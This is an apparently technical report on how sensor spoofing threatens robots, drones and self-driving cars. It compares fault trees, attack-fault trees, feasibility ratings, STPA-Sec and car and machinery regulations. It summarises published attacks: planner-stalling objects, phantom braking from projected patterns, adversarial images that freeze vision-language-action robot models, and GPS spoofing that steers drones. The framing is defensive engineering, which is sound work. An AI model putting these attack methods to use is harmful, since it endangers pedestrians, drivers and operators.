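The last pair in the table is the most independent. Deceiving the receiver requires a radio signal, while Son and colleagues describe a published attack on wheel sensors that used a magnetic device placed close to the wheel. The robot could still lose the benefit of this independence if its position filter gives one of the two sensors too much weight.

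If one signal or object can deceive both sensors in a pair, the designer should count them as one sensor for that attack. Suppose a drone has five gyroscopes and uses a majority vote, so it can tolerate two false readings. If three of the gyroscopes are the same model and the other two are each a different model, one sound could disturb the three identical chips and make false readings the majority. If the drone instead has two chips of one model, two of a second and one of a third, it can tolerate a sound that disturbs a single model, because at least three readings remain correct.

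Extra sensors don't solve the problems in the last column, because their readings go through the same fusion code. The designer can change the fusion rule or give one sensor a path that bypasses it, as with the delivery robot's separate kerb sensor.

A "no" in the table could be wrong if the tests behind it missed an effect. Son and colleagues found no resonance in five gyroscopes whose data sheets listed resonant frequencies, and warned that their frequency steps may have been too coarse. The test also covers only one cause at a time. An attacker with both a loudspeaker and a laser could disturb two independent groups of sensors, so the designer still has to decide how many simultaneous attacks the robot should withstand.

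## How fault trees and hazard analysis treat a deliberate attacker

Before a robot goes on sale, its designers have to list the ways it could hurt someone and decide which ones need safeguards, a process called hazard analysis. Engineers developed its main methods for broken parts and human mistakes, so many of the calculations start from how often each part fails. They disagree about how the analysis should account for a single attack that can deceive two sensors.

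### A fault tree for a missed pedestrian

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an accident, called the top event, and works down to its causes. Engineers have used them since the 1960s, according to *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (2022). An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen to cause the one above, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. The engineer keeps dividing events into their causes until only basic events remain, which are simple enough that someone can measure how often they happen.

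Suppose the delivery robot carries a camera and a lidar, and stops for a pedestrian if either of them detects one. The top event is "the robot fails to see a pedestrian". Below it is an AND gate with two basic events, a miss by the camera and a miss by the lidar. If each sensor misses once in 1,000 encounters (an illustrative figure) and the misses are independent, the engineer multiplies the two chances:

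0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million

If the robot stopped only when both sensors detected the pedestrian, the AND gate would become an OR gate. The chances would then add up to almost 2 in 1,000.

The multiplication is too optimistic, because heavy rain or a splash of mud can affect both sensors at once. A common way to allow for this is the beta-factor method, which assumes that a fixed share of each sensor's failures comes from a cause that affects the other sensor too. If that share is 5%, the top event needs an OR gate with two branches:

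both sensors miss separately: (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.9 in a million

a shared cause makes both miss: 0.05 × 0.001 = 50 in a million

A shared cause such as rain or mud, behind only one miss in 20, raises the robot's chance of overlooking someone from about one in a million to about 51 in a million. Adding a third sensor would hardly help if the same rain or mud affected it, since the 50 in a million from the shared cause would remain.

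Engineers summarise a tree by listing its minimal cut sets, which are combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the accident only if every event in the combination occurs. This tree has two. One contains the separate misses by the camera and the lidar, and the other contains only the shared cause. A cut set with a single event deserves attention first, because that event alone is enough to cause the accident.

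### Adding the attack

The designer can now add a third branch, "one attack hides the pedestrian from both sensors". Such an attack is plausible because a single altered object escaped detection by both a camera and a lidar in the experiments. The new branch adds another cut set with a single event.

If the attack works 30% of the time, the chance that the robot fails to see the pedestrian during an attack is 0.3, almost 6,000 times the risk of 51 in a million without an attack. With more reliable sensors that miss only once in 10,000 encounters, the risk without an attack falls to about 5 in a million, but the risk during an attack is still 0.3.

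To get one figure for the robot's overall risk, the designer also needs to know what fraction of encounters, a, someone attacks:

risk per encounter ≈ (1 − a) × 0.000051 + a × 0.3

Whether attacks add more risk than faults depends almost entirely on how often attacks occur, which nobody has measured. At one attack per million encounters, attacks add only 0.3 in a million to the risk. At one per 1,000, they add 300 in a million, about six times the risk from faults. The two risks are equal at about one attack per 5,900 encounters.

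### One tree for attacks and faults

Some researchers put attacks and faults in the same tree. Rajesh Kumar and Mariëlle Stoelinga gave the combined diagram its best-known form in 2017, in *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees*. They joined the fault tree to the attack tree, a similar diagram that security engineers use, with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it underneath. Their software can search the combined tree for the most likely route to an accident, or for the most likely route an attacker could complete within a given time and budget.

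The best reason to combine the trees is that some cut sets contain both an attack and a fault. Suppose an attacker can hide a pedestrian from the lidar 90% of the time but can't affect the camera. A security team might dismiss this attack because the camera should still see the pedestrian, while a safety team might accept the camera's occasional misses because the lidar should compensate. Only the combined tree contains the cut set in which the attack hides the pedestrian from the lidar and the camera also misses them.

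The camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000 on average, so such an attack succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts. But the attacker can wait for conditions in which the camera performs poorly. If it misses one pedestrian in 20 when the sun is low, an attack at sunset succeeds 4.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.05). The designer should therefore calculate the probability of this cut set using the camera's miss rate in its worst conditions instead of its average.

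A single risk figure for the whole tree is harder to defend. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) warns that safety and security often use different measures, and that merging them ignores the differences. The paper proposes calculating how reliable the system remains for each amount an attacker might spend. It applies this method to attacks on an oil pipeline, but the method also suits the delivery robot. The table below uses illustrative costs and assumes that attacks on a single sensor always work.

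| What the attacker does | Cost | Chance that the robot misses the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 51 in a million |
| Hides the pedestrian from the camera | $100 | 1,000 in a million |
| Hides the pedestrian from both sensors with one attack | $5,000 | 300,000 in a million |
| Hides the pedestrian from the lidar | $10,000 | 1,000 in a million |

An attacker would have no reason to choose the last row, because the camera attack achieves the same result for $100. The other rows form a Pareto front, the set of options for which no alternative is both cheaper and more damaging. The designer can use it to compare defences without guessing how often people attack robots. A more reliable lidar would improve the first two rows but not the third, while a check that made the joint attack work only 3% of the time would cut the figure in the third row to 30,000 in a million.

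Even the costs in such a table are uncertain, so *Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees* (2019) leaves times and costs as unknowns and calculates the values for which an attack could succeed. *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) adds defences to the combined tree and applies the method to electricity grids and aerospace. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) presents software tools for analysing safety and security together.

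### Why an attacker has no failure rate

Other engineers object that an attack doesn't belong in a probability calculation because an attacker's decision has no stable frequency. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft European standard for protecting machines against tampering, takes this position in its introduction, which states that the probability of a malicious attempt "cannot be predicted" and that engineers can assess the risk only by its impact on functional safety.

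A lidar that failed once in 10,000 hours last year will probably fail about as often this year. The number of attacks can change much faster, for example if someone posts instructions online or a company lays off angry staff. Unlike faults, attackers also respond to defences.

Suppose one attack on the robot works 30% of the time and another works 20% of the time, and attackers have so far used them equally often, for an average success rate of 25%. The designer then blocks the more effective attack completely. Attackers who notice the change will switch to the attack that still works, so the average will fall only to 20%. A fault tree that treats attacks like faults, with fixed frequencies, would put the new average at 10%, because half of the attempts would still use the blocked attack and the rest would succeed 20% of the time. It would show an improvement of 15 percentage points, three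 times the actual 5.

This is a strong objection to estimating a, but the tree is still useful because its cut sets don't depend on the frequencies. A designer can also assume that the attack is under way and calculate the chance of harm, which is 0.3 in the example. That figure comes from experiments rather than guesses about motives, and the designer can set a target for it.

Spoofing of satellite navigation signals near a conflict is a partial exception, because the people responsible usually aren't targeting the robot and won't react to its defences. Records of past interference are therefore a better guide to how often it will happen than they are for targeted attacks, though they can go out of date quickly when a conflict starts or moves.

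### Rating how hard an attack is

Carmakers have to decide which attacks to deal with first. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the international cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, they rate how feasible each attack is, from very low to high. They combine this rating with the severity of the consequences to get a risk value from 1 to 5.

One method in the standard scores an attack on its preparation time, the attacker's expertise, the knowledge of the target required, the opportunity to reach the target, and the equipment needed. These factors largely overlap with the access, knowledge and equipment that researchers list when they describe an attacker. A higher score means a harder attack. In the annex's example scheme, a total of up to 13 makes the attack's feasibility high, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

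The table applies these scores to two attacks on a car. The scores are illustrative judgements, and another engineer might reasonably change some of them.

| | Phantom vehicle made with mirrors | Object that hides from camera and lidar, designed from scratch | The same object, printed from a published file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a week: 1 | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
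| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Confidential: 7 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 5 | 35 | 5 |
| Feasibility | High | Very low | High |

The last two columns describe the same object. The attack's feasibility rises from very low to high as soon as someone publishes the file, although nothing about the car has changed. A manufacturer that rated the attack only once, during development, would keep relying on an outdated rating.

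The standard also allows a simpler rating based on how close the attacker has to get. An attack over the internet rates high, and one that requires physical access rates very low. This makes sense for hacking, where a remote attacker can reach thousands of cars, but it works poorly for sensor spoofing. An attacker who uses mirrors has to carry them to the roadside, yet mirror attacks are among the cheapest and simplest that researchers have tested.

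A feasibility rating measures how difficult an attack is to carry out, which the designer can study and increase. It does not measure how often the attack will happen. A highly feasible attack may never happen because nobody wants to carry it out, and a determined group may spend months on a difficult one.

The draft machinery standard uses similar ratings. According to *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, an October 2026 article by the consultancy IBF Solutions, manufacturers rate the machine's exposure, the attacker's capabilities and the time available. These ratings determine which of four security levels, SRSL0 to SRSL3, each safety function needs. The consultancy describes the top level as being for an attack that is highly probable or almost certain, which is hard to reconcile with the draft's statement that nobody can predict the probability of an attack. Manufacturers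 with limited budgets need some way to rank attacks, so they tend to judge likelihood even if they call it something else.

### Starting from unsafe commands

Fault trees and feasibility ratings both help engineers analyse accidents and attacks they have already thought of. Bulusu argues that many failures of computer-controlled machines arise without any single flawed part, because control engineers assume that noise stays within known bounds, while security researchers assume that an adversary will break such assumptions on purpose. A tree of component failures can easily miss an accident in which every component worked correctly.

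William Young and Nancy Leveson developed a method that looks for these accidents. It is called STPA-Sec, and it extends Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to security. They described it in articles in 2013 and 2014, arguing that engineers should decide which losses they have to prevent before they study how attackers might cause them. The analysis has five steps:

1. List the losses that matter, such as an injury to a pedestrian.
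2. List the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to those losses, such as the robot standing in the path of traffic.
3. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what, and which readings come back.
4. For each command, work out when it would be unsafe. A command can be missing, present when it should not be, badly timed, or wrong in duration.
5. Find out what could lead to each unsafe command, including faults, misunderstandings and attacks.

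The table shows the fourth and fifth steps for one command, the delivery robot's order to stop. The robot's route crosses a railway line at a level crossing.

| How the command is unsafe | Example | False reading that could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The robot doesn't stop for a pedestrian | The pedestrian disappears from the sensor data |
| Present when it should not be | The robot stops on the level crossing | A phantom obstacle appears beyond the rails |
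| Too late | The robot stops after it has entered the road | The robot's position seems farther from the kerb |
| Ends too soon | The robot pulls out in front of a car | The car seems farther away |

The fault tree for a missed pedestrian could not contain the second row, in which the robot detects an obstacle and stops on the level crossing, as its designers intended. An engineer could draw another tree with "the robot stops on the level crossing" at the top, but only after thinking of that accident. STPA-Sec leads the engineer to that accident because it requires them to work out when each command would be dangerous, including commands that everyone regards as safe.

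The result is often a rule that doesn't depend on the cause. For example, the designer might require that the robot start across the rails only if it could finish crossing without its forward sensors. That rule would help against a phantom, a dirty lens or a software crash, and the designer doesn't have to predict which will happen.

STPA-Sec has the disadvantage of producing a long list of scenarios with no ranking. A robot with dozens of commands could have hundreds of scenarios, and the quality of the list depends on the people who write it. The methods therefore work best together. STPA-Sec can supply the accidents to analyse, a combined tree can show which of them a single attack can cause, and feasibility ratings can help decide which attacks to deal with first. Designers shouldn't accept a cut set in which one attack alone can kill someone, even if its feasibility rating is low, because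 the rating could change suddenly.

### What the rules for cars require

Separate standards for cars deal with broken parts, sensors that work but misunderstand what is in front of them, and attackers.

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a car's electronics malfunction. For the most serious hazards, it gives a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours of operation. There is no equivalent target for attacks. The standard does require companies to maintain communication between their functional safety and cybersecurity staff. It also requires an analysis of dependent failures, such as those with a common cause, and an engineer looking for attacks could start from the results.

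ISO 26262's exposure rating is misleading when there is an attacker. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, by how well people could control it, and by exposure, which is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. A situation that accounts for less than 1% of driving time has a low exposure rating, which can lead to a less demanding safety level. This is reasonable for a random fault, which will probably happen somewhere else, but an attacker can choose to cause the malfunction in the dangerous situation, for example by waiting at a level crossing.

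ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when equipment works as built but isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera mistaking a shadow for a lorry. It also covers foreseeable misuse by people, but not attacks on a vehicle's security, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434. This boundary is awkward for spoofing. A pattern of leaves that makes a camera misread a sign falls under ISO 21448, but the same pattern falls under ISO/SAE 21434 if someone prints it and sticks it on the sign. A company with a separate team for each standard could find that neither team has tested the pattern.

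Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but a carmaker must meet the cybersecurity requirements of UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) to get a vehicle approved under it. UNECE is the UN's economic commission for Europe, but countries well beyond Europe apply its vehicle regulations. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, by Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, the regulation's requirements correspond closely to ISO/SAE 21434.

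The manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" of the vehicle's parts and their interactions with one another and with outside systems. It must keep that assessment current, which would catch a change like the published file in the example. It must also put proportionate protections in place, test them before approval, and report on new attacks at least once a year. Approval authorities must refuse a vehicle if the manufacturer skipped the assessment or ignored any threat the regulation lists.

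UN Regulation 155 avoids the dispute about frequencies. It defines risk as the potential for a threat to exploit a vulnerability and cause harm, without mentioning probability.

The regulation lists spoofed messages as a threat, with satellite navigation as one example. A supplement in force since January 2024 improved the explanations and examples of spoofing, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2023), a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The standard protection is for the vehicle to check that messages are authentic and unaltered. This helps with signed satellite data but not against a mirror, because the mirror returns the lidar's own light.

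A mirror may not count as a cybersecurity threat, because the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". But broader wording elsewhere in the regulation suggests that manufacturers should include it. They must consider "any other relevant risk" besides the listed threats, and must find another protection if a listed one is insufficient. A carmaker that has read the published experiments would struggle to argue that the risk is irrelevant.

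### What the rules for machines require

UN Regulation 155 doesn't apply to factory robot arms, and its vehicle categories probably exclude small pavement robots. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, has cybersecurity requirements that apply only where cybersecurity affects safety. A manufacturer therefore has to consider an attack that could disable a protective stop, but not one that only steals production data.

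From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive. It requires control systems to withstand external influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. The requirement applies "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks", which leaves manufacturers some room for judgement.

This wording fits spoofing well, because a false laser pulse is an external influence on the control system even if it alters no software. A separate requirement to protect safety-critical software and data against corruption fits less well, since the attacker may not alter either.

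The regulation also has rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which would probably include the delivery robot. Such a machine must work in an enclosed zone, carry devices that detect nearby people, animals and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk assessment. A public pavement can't be enclosed, so the delivery robot depends on detection. An attack that hides a pedestrian from its sensors therefore defeats the main protection the regulation requires.

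Manufacturers must estimate the severity and probability of a possible injury. The draft standard meant to help them comply classes the probability of an attack as unpredictable. One way to satisfy both the requirement and the standard is to assume that an attack happens and estimate the probability of injury given that attack, as in the fault tree's figure of 0.3.

The draft standard also states that "Vulnerabilities cannot create new hazards." This is true if the manufacturer has already listed every hazard. Any sensible list would include the delivery robot hitting a pedestrian, which an attacker could cause. But a manufacturer that treats stopping as safe everywhere may have left out stopping on the level crossing, and an attack could be the first thing to reveal the omission. The statement is dangerous if a manufacturer takes it as a reason not to look for more hazards.

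Most of the protections that IBF Solutions describes also act too late to prevent spoofing. They include passwords, digital signatures on data inside the machine, and checks that the software is genuine. If the system detects altered data, the machine has to go to a safe state. These protections are useful against someone who substitutes data inside the machine, but a spoofed lidar passes all the checks because the false reading is already in the data when the lidar signs it and sends it on.

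Manufacturers have little time to prepare, because the standard was still at its final vote in October 2026, about three and a half months before the regulation applies. Four industry associations had asked the European Commission to postpone the cybersecurity requirements until December 2027, when the EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes full effect. *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), from the machine-tool industry association CECIMO, argues that two rounds of compliance work would be unmanageable, especially for small companies.

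According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, the associations put the cost at more than 1 million euros per platform design. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed any delay, arguing that companies that had not prepared since the requirements became known would not prepare if given more time. The associations have a fair point about missing standards, but robots remain just as easy to spoof while those standards are late. *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), an August note from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, still gives 20 January 2027 as the date the regulation starts to apply.

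More requirements will follow for machines that use AI to keep people safe. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French organisation that studies workplace risks, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example. A law that took effect in July 2026 moves the technical rules for such systems from the EU's AI Act into the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them. The rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include protection against inputs designed to make a model fail, such as a printed pattern that hides a pedestrian from a neural network. Until the new rules arrive, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act, but the requirement to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts applies to their machines from January.

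## Whether a safe stop can itself be exploited

Stopping is a good failsafe only if a stopped robot does little harm. That condition may not hold if the attacker wants the robot to stop, if the failsafe relies on the spoofed sensor, or if the robot stops in a dangerous place. An attacker who halts a delivery robot on a level crossing combines the first and third problems, but each problem needs its own remedy.

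### Making a robot stop on purpose

An attacker may not have to spoof a sensor to halt a self-driving car. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for situations in which planning software gives up a normal manoeuvre without good reason. Their program, PlanFuzz, adds ordinary objects such as cardboard boxes and parked bicycles to recorded driving scenes, and keeps adjusting them to bring the planner closer to a wrong decision. The objects must stay out of the car's direct path, because a car should stop for anything there.

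PlanFuzz found nine flaws in three planners from the open-source systems Apollo and Autoware. Seven could stop a car permanently, an eighth could keep it from reaching its destination, and the ninth caused an emergency stop. In one simulation, a car driven by Apollo waited forever at an empty intersection because of two bicycles parked beside the road. The planner treated any bicycle within 5 metres of a lane's centre as waiting its turn, although even a motorway lane extends only about 1.8 metres from its centre.

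The researchers also drove a real car along a marked lane past a cardboard box and a rubbish bin, then ran Autoware's software on the recorded lidar data. In every frame, the planner's output was to stop. Because a person was driving, the test shows what the planner would have done but not how the traffic behind would have reacted.

In these attacks the sensors reported the boxes and bicycles correctly, so a spoofing detector would not have caught them. Only one of the nine flaws looked like a programming mistake. The other eight came from generous safety margins or cautious assumptions about what other road users would do, and Wan and colleagues warn that making the planner less cautious could cause collisions.

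Spoofing can produce the same result. In the stereo-camera attack by Bhupathiraju and colleagues, half a second of false depth readings triggered emergency braking. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of that vehicle seem closer to the car behind. The attack also worked in simulation at speeds of up to 40 kilometres per hour, and existing defences did not prevent it. *DoubleStar* describes an earlier long-range attack that added false obstacles to stereo depth estimates.

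Sara Rampazzi, who led the Florida research, points out that hard braking could endanger the vehicles behind. Suppose a car travelling at 40 kilometres per hour brakes to a halt at 8 metres per second squared. The driver behind, at the same speed, is one second (11 metres) back, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car will hit the first at about 34 kilometres per hour. If the first car instead releases its brakes after half a second, when the false obstacle disappears, the gap never falls below about 5 metres. The danger therefore depends partly on how long the car keeps braking.

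Attackers can also halt robot arms. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. They altered images to make the model output a command to do nothing, changing each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255. One altered image could work against many instructions. The attack succeeded 76.2% of the time on average, ranging from 59.8% to 95.4% across three models. Random noise froze one of the models 8.3% of the time and never froze the other two.

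The attacker needed full knowledge of the model, and the tests used images from robotics benchmarks, so this is weaker evidence about real factories than the driving test is about real roads. But Wang and colleagues give two good reasons to take freezing seriously. A wrong movement often shifts the robot's camera and spoils the altered view, whereas a frozen robot keeps looking at the same scene. A frozen robot can also look as if it has finished its task or is on standby, which could delay someone from stepping in.

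### Steering a drone through its failsafe

A drone that loses its satellite signal may hover until the signal returns. Waiting is sensible after an ordinary interruption, but the returning signal could be counterfeit.

In *Tractor Beam*, Noh, Kwon and colleagues (2019) looked for a way to remove hostile drones from places such as airports without crashing them. With government approval, they transmitted false GPS signals to four consumer drones and sorted the drones by how they responded to losing the real signal and to receiving a new one.

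| When GPS fails | When a signal returns | Drones | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers without GPS | Hovers using GPS | DJI Phantom 3 and Phantom 4 | Steered in field tests, within 20° and 3° of the intended direction |
| Hovers without GPS | Resumes its route | Parrot Bebop 2 | Steered in field tests, within 10° |
| Hovers without GPS | Stays in the failsafe until a pilot intervenes | 3DR Solo | Steered in simulation, within 9°, by not triggering the failsafe |
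| Lands | Stays in the failsafe | None found | Not tested |

The two DJI drones show how an attacker can steer a drone that is programmed to stay still. The false signal first made the receiver lose the real one, and the drone switched to hovering without GPS. The receiver then locked onto the false signal, and the drone went back to using GPS to hold its position. When the false position drifted east, the software responded as if wind were blowing the drone east and flew it west, while calculating that the drone was staying in place.

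The Phantom 4 was harder to spoof because it also used GLONASS, the Russian satellite system. The attack worked only after the researchers interfered with those signals too. The Parrot drone resumed its planned route as soon as it accepted the false signal. The researchers then steered it by choosing a false position from which the next waypoint lay in the direction they wanted it to fly.

Once the 3DR Solo's failsafe had switched the drone to holding its altitude without GPS, false signals had no further effect unless the pilot switched it back. To steer the Solo, Noh and colleagues had to avoid triggering the failsafe by keeping the false movement close enough to what the motion sensors measured. They managed this in simulation but did not try it in flight.

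These results favour a failsafe that doesn't end by itself, as the ISO standard requires of a car after a minimal risk manoeuvre. But drones often lose GPS between tall buildings, and a pilot would have to intervene each time. A drone with a downward-facing camera might avoid this by checking the returning signal before relying on it. If the satellite position is moving east at 2 metres per second while the ground below appears stationary, the drone should keep ignoring GPS. The Phantom 4 already used optical sensors to hover when GPS failed, so this check might not need extra hardware.

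A drone can accept a false position even if its receiver never loses the signal. *PX4 autopilot hijacking strategy* (Suh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens in PX4. At first the position filter compares the false satellite readings with the motion sensors and resists them, so the drone stays on its route. Once the disagreement grows past a threshold, the filter resets its estimate to the satellite position. If that position is 20 metres south of the route, the drone flies north to correct an error that doesn't exist.

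ArduPilot's filter resets in much the same way. After a long disagreement, it would be safer to land or hover using other sensors, since the filter can't determine which side is wrong. PX4's newer comparison of two satellite receivers may not help, because one counterfeit signal could deceive both. Suh and colleagues report that they could control where the drone went using GPS signals alone, though so far only in simulation. They leave flight tests to future work.

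### Stopping in the wrong place

The best evidence about dangerous stops comes from robotaxis on public roads. None of the incidents below involved spoofing, but a car with spoofed sensors could stop in the same places.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her at about 30 kilometres per hour and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, calculates from the investigators' reports that it started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped. It dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour. *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) reports that she was critically injured.

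According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software was programmed to either stay put or pull out of traffic after a collision, depending on what the car had hit and where. It misclassified this collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over. The investigators found no faulty hardware or software. Koopman notes that the pedestrian's legs were visible to one of the cameras throughout, but the software didn't recognise them.

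The car had already stopped in a stable condition, and it did the extra harm while trying to reach a better one. To pull over safely, it would have needed to know what was underneath it. A car whose sensors are being spoofed has even less reason to rely on its picture of the surroundings, so it should need strong evidence before it moves again. Koopman adds that a "minimal risk condition" doesn't guarantee minimal risk.

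Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The recall covered 950 driving systems, which together would drive 10 million miles in 15 weeks if each drove 100 miles a day.

Staying put caused trouble two years later, on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. Someone had to retrieve a car manually at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

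According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut caused so many requests at once that some cars waited a long time for an answer, which added to the congestion.

Other causes have produced similar results. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis were affected on the evening of 31 March. According to The Republic, an American newspaper, some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026)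 mentions online videos in which other vehicles had run into the back of stopped cars. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

These incidents show that a stop can delay an ambulance or cause a rear-end crash even when the stopping car hits nobody. They also suggest what an attacker could achieve by stopping many cars at once. Spoofing 1,500 lidars separately would be impractical, but a false satellite signal can cover a wide area and could stop all the robotaxis there that are designed to stop when their satellite position looks doubtful. A car that can also find its position with lidar and a map has less need to stop.

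### Limiting, staggering and confirming stops

Engineers who prefer stopping can reply that these are reasons to design better stops. A car that brakes for a phantom obstacle usually causes a delay, while one that ignores a real pedestrian may kill someone. Engineers can also make needless stops less harmful.

One way is to brake only as hard as the distance requires. The necessary deceleration is:

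deceleration = speed² / (2 × distance)

At 40 kilometres per hour, a car can stop for an obstacle 40 metres ahead by slowing at about 1.5 metres per second squared, which is gentle enough for the driver behind to react. It can check for the obstacle again while it slows, and release the brakes if other sensors show that the road is clear.

This works less well for close obstacles. If a parked vehicle is 20 metres ahead, the car needs to slow at 3.1 metres per second squared. Bhupathiraju and colleagues made objects appear up to 12 metres closer with one camera. An error that large would raise the required deceleration to 7.7, close to the limit of the brakes, and leave the car almost no time for a second check.

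Planners can also adjust their safety margins. Apollo keeps 0.4 metres away from obstacles at the side of its lane. If boxes stood at both edges of a 2.8-metre lane, only 2 metres would be usable, and Apollo would treat the lane as blocked because it models the car as 2.11 metres wide. With a margin of 0.2 metres, the car could get through. Wan and colleagues suggest varying such margins with speed, because a slow car can safely pass closer to a box than a fast one. They warn that the right margin also depends on the road and the vehicle, and leave the design to future work.

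A company can stagger stops across its fleet. During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so particular cars might have to move first to clear the jam. The commentary argues that this may be difficult if the company treats each car as independent. Staggering is possible only when the cars can safely keep driving for a while, so it is a better response to a doubtful satellite signal than to a phantom pedestrian.

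Human confirmation works well for isolated stops, but many simultaneous requests would cause long delays. If 30 people each need 2 minutes per request, they can handle 15 a minute, so 1,500 requests arriving together would take 100 minutes to clear. The robots' connection to these people can also fail. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut knocked out mobile phone networks, and warns about what hundreds of frozen robotaxis could do in an earthquake, flood or fire.

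The Cruise crash suggests that human confirmation is most useful after an emergency stop, before the car moves again. A person is too slow to approve the stop itself, but can often approve the next movement. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. If the car had waited for them, they might have realised that the pedestrian was underneath, since they had video of the collision. A car on a level crossing can't wait for an answer, so it needs a rule for leaving without approval.

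### Comparing the harm of stopping and continuing

Designers can compare the two choices by their expected harm, which is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. In the simplest version, a warning might be true or false, and continuing causes an accident only if it is true:

expected harm of continuing = p × C

expected harm of stopping = S

Stopping is better than continuing when p is greater than S / C, where p is the probability that continuing would cause an accident, C is the harm the accident would do, and S is the expected harm of stopping at a given place, including rear-end crashes and delays to other people.

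Suppose hitting a pedestrian counts as 100 units of harm. The other figures in this table are also illustrative.

| Where the car would stop | Expected harm of stopping (S) | Stop if p is greater than |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet side street | 0.05 | 0.05% |
| Busy city street | 1 | 1% |
| Motorway lane | 10 | 10% |
| Level crossing | 50 | 50% |

The defenders' reply is strongest when the car detects a pedestrian directly ahead. Most such detections are real, so p is far above every figure in the table, and the car should brake wherever it is. Even if nine out of ten detected pedestrians were phantoms created by attackers, p would be about 10%, and braking would still be much better on a city street.

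By contrast, when attacks are rare, a vague warning that a sensor might be spoofed might have only a 0.2% chance of reflecting a real attack. Even if every real attack led to a collision, that chance would justify stopping on the side street but not in the other three places. There the car should slow down, check its other sensors, and look for somewhere better to stop.

An attacker who wants to cause a stop also changes S. Suppose 99% of a car's route is like the side street and 1% is like the level crossing. If a random fault stops the car, the average harm is about 0.55 units. An attacker can wait for the level crossing, where the harm is 50 units, about 90 times as much. A designer who expects deliberate stops should therefore concentrate on the worst place on the route, for example by choosing a route that avoids the crossing.

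One robotaxi stopped on a wide street may delay traffic by a few seconds, but ten can block an ambulance. The value of S for each car therefore rises with the number already stopped nearby, and a car that decides by itself will underestimate it.

After the car has stopped, it can use the same comparison to decide whether to move somewhere safer. Moving is worthwhile if it risks less harm than it avoids. In the table's terms, moving from a motorway lane (10 units of harm) to a shoulder (1 unit) is worth a risk of up to 9 units. Moving from a city street to the kerb avoids at most 1 unit, so even a 1% chance of dragging someone under the car would be too much if dragging also counts as 100 units. Koopman argues that the Cruise car had enough recent information to require at least a remote operator's approval before it moved again.

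Recovery methods can reduce the risk of such a movement by giving the car a few more seconds of reliable control, but they don't reveal what is in its way.

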